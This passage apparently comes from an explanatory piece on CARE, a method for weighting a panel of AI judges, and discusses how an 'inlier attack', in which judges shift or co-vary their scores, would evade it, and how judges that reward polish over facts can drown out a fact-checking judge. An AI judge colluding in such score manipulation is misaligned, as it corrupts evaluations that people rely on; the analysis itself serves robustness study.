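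CARE's weights would change little under an inlier attack. Adding a constant to one judge's scores does not change any covariance. If two judges' scores move up and down together by 0.3σ, they create a shared pattern, but on a panel of five with typical correlations it is more than 25 times weaker than the pattern from quality. CARE is therefore unlikely to treat the attack as quality, and equally unlikely to isolate it without a long record. The method also needs more judges than most panels have.

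Assuming that the strongest shared pattern is quality can give the panel's best judge too little weight. If most judges reward polish, as they did with the tutoring pitch, a judge that checks the facts follows the shared pattern less closely and loses weight. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify quality.
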